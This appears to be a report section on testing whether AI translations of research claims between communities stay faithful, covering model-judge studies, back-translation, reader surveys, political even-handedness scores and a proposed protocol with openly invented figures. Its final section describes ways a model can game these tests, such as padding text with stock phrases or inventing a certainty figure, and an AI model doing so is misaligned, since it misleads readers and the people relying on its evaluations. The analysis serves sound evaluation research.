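Kaliutau tested whether model judges still catch a changed claim when the prose around it changes too. The test used 80 English passages on different topics, with one planted change in each. Forty changes affected possibility (for example, "may" became "will"), 29 affected frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 affected precision.

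In one version of each passage, only one sentence differed from the original. In the other, Gemma 4 31B also reworded the surrounding sentences but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models judged whether each version preserved the original's meaning, with instructions not to fact-check it. They also judged the reworded version with a checklist of things to compare, such as frequency and scope, added to the prompt. The right verdict was always "no", so the table counts mistakes.

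| Judge | Wrongly approved: planted change only | Rest of passage rewritten | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages with usable verdicts for both versions, rewriting raised false approvals by 23.3 percentage points (GLM) to 60.0 points (DeepSeek). The checklist lowered them by 24.0 points (GLM) to 76.0 points (DeepSeek). Chance is a poor explanation even for the smallest effect. GLM switched from rejection to approval on 17 of 73 passages when the surrounding prose changed, and never switched the other way. If both directions were equally likely, all 17 switches would go the same way about once in 65,000 tries.

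In the passage about mistaking familiarity for understanding, DeepSeek rejected the change from "often" to "always" when nothing else had changed. When the passage was also reworded, it approved the text, though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It rejected the same text when given the checklist. DeepSeek had found the change both with and without the checklist, so in this case the checklist seems to have altered what it counted as a difference in meaning. Other mistakes may have been oversights, since none of Gemma's 61 explanations for approving a rewritten passage contained both the old word and the new one.

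The study has several limits. One annotator chose all the planted changes, and one model, Gemma, did all the rewriting and was also one of the judges. In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 contained another possible change in meaning that nobody had planned. These extra changes gave the judges more reasons to reject a rewrite, so they don't excuse the approvals. But they make the checklist result harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite over another change and missed the planted one. Of 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing or unusable, though the missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any effect. Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards for completeness and controls.

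It's also unclear how many good translations the checklist would reject. A judge could avoid every wrong approval by rejecting everything, so Kaliutau included versions that differed from the source only in a heading. The judges accepted nearly all of them, though GLM accepted 95% without the checklist and 90% with it. But a new heading is far easier to judge than a faithful paraphrase in which every word has changed.

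The checklist takes so little effort that it is still worth using. The results also support showing a judge one pair of matching claims at a time, since all four judges made fewer mistakes when the rest of the passage was unchanged. None of the four is among the strongest current models, which may make fewer mistakes.

### Back-translation

Translators of questionnaires have long used back-translation, which means translating the finished text back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. An assistant could do the same between communities. If a model that has never seen the nap study turns the newsletter item back into an abstract, and the abstract reads "napping reduced near-misses", the researchers can see that the association they reported has become a causal claim. Back-translation is also good at exposing missing numbers and claims, and it doesn't require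 anyone from the receiving community.

The main weakness of back-translation is that it can hide an error by correcting it. Suppose a newsletter item for nurses overstates a study's finding by saying that naps prevent near-misses. A model trained on thousands of medical abstracts may translate this back as "napping was associated with fewer near-misses", because abstracts usually put it that way. The researchers will approve the back-translation, but the nurses will see only the newsletter item, which still says that naps prevent near-misses.

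A perfect round trip can also hide a difference, as it did with "knows how to" in English and Japanese. A match shows only that someone who knows the source community's habits could reconstruct the claim. The texts may also differ even when both translations are correct, because correct translations don't always undo each other, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely.

### Asking people

Members of the source community can judge whether a translation states their view, much as they would in an Ideological Turing Test. An epidemiologist would object if the translation turned "recall bias" into an accusation of prejudice. But people may endorse a version that makes them look better than the original did, and they may overlook wording that would mislead outsiders because they already know what it means. The same epidemiologist might accept "a significant drop" in the newsletter because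 she knows the researchers meant statistically significant.

Comprehension questions show what the receiving community took from a translation, including anything readers inferred. The editor could ask a few nurses how sure the researchers are, whom they studied and what they did. On their own, though, the answers can't show that the item is right. Nurses may understand a distorted text perfectly, or answer correctly because they already knew about the study.

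Researchers have begun to study how well readers understand text that models have simplified, for example in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). *ReLay* (2026) cites a finding that only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for plain-language summaries. It also reports that medical writers spend over 165 minutes on each summary, and that drafting with a model cuts this time by more than 40%. That saves more than an hour, enough time to ask several readers three questions.

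### Equal treatment of two sides

Another test measures whether a model treats opposing political views alike. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), models responded to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an argument supporting the Democrats' health care policy and one for an argument supporting the Republicans'. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether a response acknowledged the other side.

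The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for that model and 94.9% for Mythos 5. These scores don't form a clean trend, because the Claude models in the 2025 comparison had a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation) and the two Mythos models didn't.

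A Claude model graded Claude, which could bias the results, and the 2026 system card still relies on a Claude grader. Anthropic responds that other graders mostly agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time and GPT-5's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar comparison agreed 85% of the time. The grader also doesn't seem to have favored Claude, since it ranked two competitors' models slightly higher.

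High agreement between graders is less reassuring than it looks, however. Two graders that each pass 90% of pairs independently will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Models may also share blind spots because they learned from similar text. And the graders didn't always apply the same standard of even-handedness. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, including pairs in which one response was neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got the more persuasive answer. A company that uses its own model as the grader is also choosing a definition of fairness, probably one that the model's training already favours.

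Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 US respondents assess answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents made 180,126 assessments, and they, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, the second strongest in those of xAI, which makes Grok, and little or none in Google's.

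Grok's maker therefore did badly with the public, although Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because the tasks differed and the versions of Grok may have too. A model can argue equally well for either side on request and still lean one way when someone asks whether to abolish the death penalty.

Perceived slant doesn't measure accuracy either. Hall told Harrison that an answer may seem neutral to users without being factually correct, and vice versa. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, the answers contained more words like "balance" and "complex", and people trusted them more. In a translation, such words could distort the argument, as when a preacher writes that God's command is plain and the translation says "this is a complex issue".

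Neither test compares an answer with a source, so neither can show that a model represented anyone faithfully. Suppose the union's letter and the hospital's reply each express 60% confidence in their main claim, and the assistant makes both sound 85% sure. A test of even-handedness would find no difference in treatment, even though the assistant overstated each side's confidence by 25 points. Such a test can even penalise a faithful translation if one side has stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts selective evidence and one-sided framing as bias even when every fact is correct, but nobody can find such selection in a translation without knowing what the author selected.

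### The nearest benchmarks

There seems to be no public benchmark for translating arguments between communities with different epistemic norms, although one may exist under another name. *DiscoX* (2025) tests translation of expert texts between Chinese and English, and scores whole passages instead of single sentences. It accounts for words whose meaning depends on the field, such as "LLM", which means a language model to a computer scientist and a master's degree to a lawyer. But the reader of the translation is an expert in the same field as the author, so both follow the same rules of evidence.

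*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) asks experts to judge English translations of Galen, the Greek physician, and uses their judgments to check automatic scores. The experts assess whether a translation conveys the concepts and claims accurately, regardless of style, and this standard would also suit arguments between communities. The study in which models restated mathematics for neighbouring specialties is the closest in spirit to this task, but it covered only one subject.

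### A proposed protocol

The tests above could complement each other, because the source community knows what the author claimed and the receiving community knows what the translation conveys. The following protocol is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an assistant has turned the researchers' abstract about naps into a newsletter item. The tester first lists the claims in each text and pairs them. An unpaired claim is an omission or an addition, and the tester can decide whether the text discloses it. A person should check the pairs, because comparing the wrong claims would make every later figure meaningless.

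Fifty epidemiologists then read the abstract, and fifty nurses read the newsletter item. Both groups answer the same questions about certainty, scope and grounds.

| Question | Epidemiologists, abstract | Nurses, newsletter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely do the authors think it is that napping itself reduced near-misses? (average answer) | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Whom do the authors make their claim about? (share who answer "the nurses in the study") | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
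| How did the authors find this out? (share who answer "by comparing nurses who napped with nurses who didn't, without assigning them") | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Readers give the authors' view rather than their own, so a nurse who firmly believes in naps can still answer 60%. The spin study by Yun and colleagues is a partial precedent. In it, models answered the same five questions about both versions of each abstract.

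People often disagree about how certain a text sounds, so the tester needs enough of them. If answers to the certainty question have a standard deviation of 25 points in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(25²/50 + 25²/50) = 5 points

and the 95% interval is about 18 ± 10, or from 8 to 28 points. The nurses almost certainly took the claim to be stronger. Measuring the gap to within 5 points would take about 200 readers in each group.

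The gap doesn't show that the assistant caused it. Nurses might read any medical finding as more certain than epidemiologists do. To find out, the tester gives the original abstract to another fifty nurses. If their average answer is a, the gap splits into two parts:

78 − 60 = (78 − a) + (a − 60)

The part in the first brackets comes from the translation, and the rest from the difference between the communities. If a is 65, the translation added 13 of the 18 points, and the assistant should look for a hedge it dropped. If a is 85, the nurses would have been 25 points too high with the abstract alone, and the translation brought them 7 points closer. The translation still needs to state the doubt more plainly, but it is better than giving them the abstract.

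The epidemiologists' 60% is only their reading of the abstract, so the tester should also ask the authors if they are available. The 60% might also be an average of two different readings, with half the readers answering 30% and half answering 90%. In that case the source is ambiguous, and the translation should probably keep the ambiguity.

The tester then repeats the test in the other direction, for example by translating a letter from the nurses for the epidemiologists. The errors may differ between the two directions, as they did when models restated mathematics. The tester should report each direction separately, because if the assistant made the epidemiologists sound surer than they are and the nurses less sure, an average would hide both errors.

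Surveys like this cost too much for everyday use. Hall told Harrison that the slant survey was too expensive to repeat regularly. A developer could survey readers about a few dozen translations and use a model judge for the rest, after testing the judge with planted errors. Suppose the tester gives the judge 40 translations with a planted error and 40 that people have confirmed as faithful. It rejects 32 of the flawed ones (80%) and 4 of the faithful ones (10%). It then rejects 24% of 1,000 ordinary translations. If p is the true share of unfaithful ones,

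0.24 = 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p)

so p is 0.20. In other words, about 200 of the 1,000 are unfaithful. The judge catches 160 of them, misses 40 and wrongly rejects 80 good translations. Among the 760 that it approves, about 1 in 19 is unfaithful.

This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones, and Kaliutau's results show that it could be far off. DeepSeek caught 84% of the planted changes when the rest of the passage was untouched, but only 22% when the rest was rewritten. Real translations change nearly everything, so the tester should plant errors in fully rewritten text.

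### Gaming the tests

Developers tend to train and select models on whatever they can score, so a test of faithfulness may stop working once they use it this way. Ramprasad and Wallace showed how easily this could happen with consistency metrics. AlignScore gave 0.33 to a one-sentence summary about the release date of a games console. When they added "The summary entails the information the document discusses", which contributes no facts, the score rose to 0.76. They picked that example for effect, but adding stock phrases typically raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. Adding an unrelated sentence copied from the source also raised scores on most of the metrics. The prompted GPT-4o mini was much harder to manipulate in this way.

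The other tests have weaknesses of their own.

| Test | How to score well without being faithful | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Keep the source's vocabulary, whether or not readers understand it | Use it only to catch texts on the wrong topic |
| Model judge | Surround a changed claim with fluent new prose | Show the judge matched claims, with a checklist |
| Back-translation | Leave technical terms in place so that they return intact | Test the readers' understanding as well |
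| Endorsement by the source community | Flatter the authors | Show members the original next to the translation |
| Comprehension questions | State the answers to the expected questions and neglect everything else | Write new questions for each text |
| Paired prompts | Give both sides equally bland answers | Compare each answer with a source |
| Perceived slant | Add "complex" and "balanced" | Check whether the author expressed that doubt |

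The proposed protocol can be gamed too. A developer could recruit epidemiologists who read abstracts generously, which would raise the 60% and shrink the gap. An assistant could also close the gap by printing "the authors are 60% sure" in the newsletter, although the authors never gave a number. Nurses would then answer the certainty question correctly because of an invented figure. Pairing up the claims should expose the added sentence if the tester does it before looking at the scores. Someone other than the developer should choose the readers and keep some of the questions and planted errors secret until the assistant has finished its translations.
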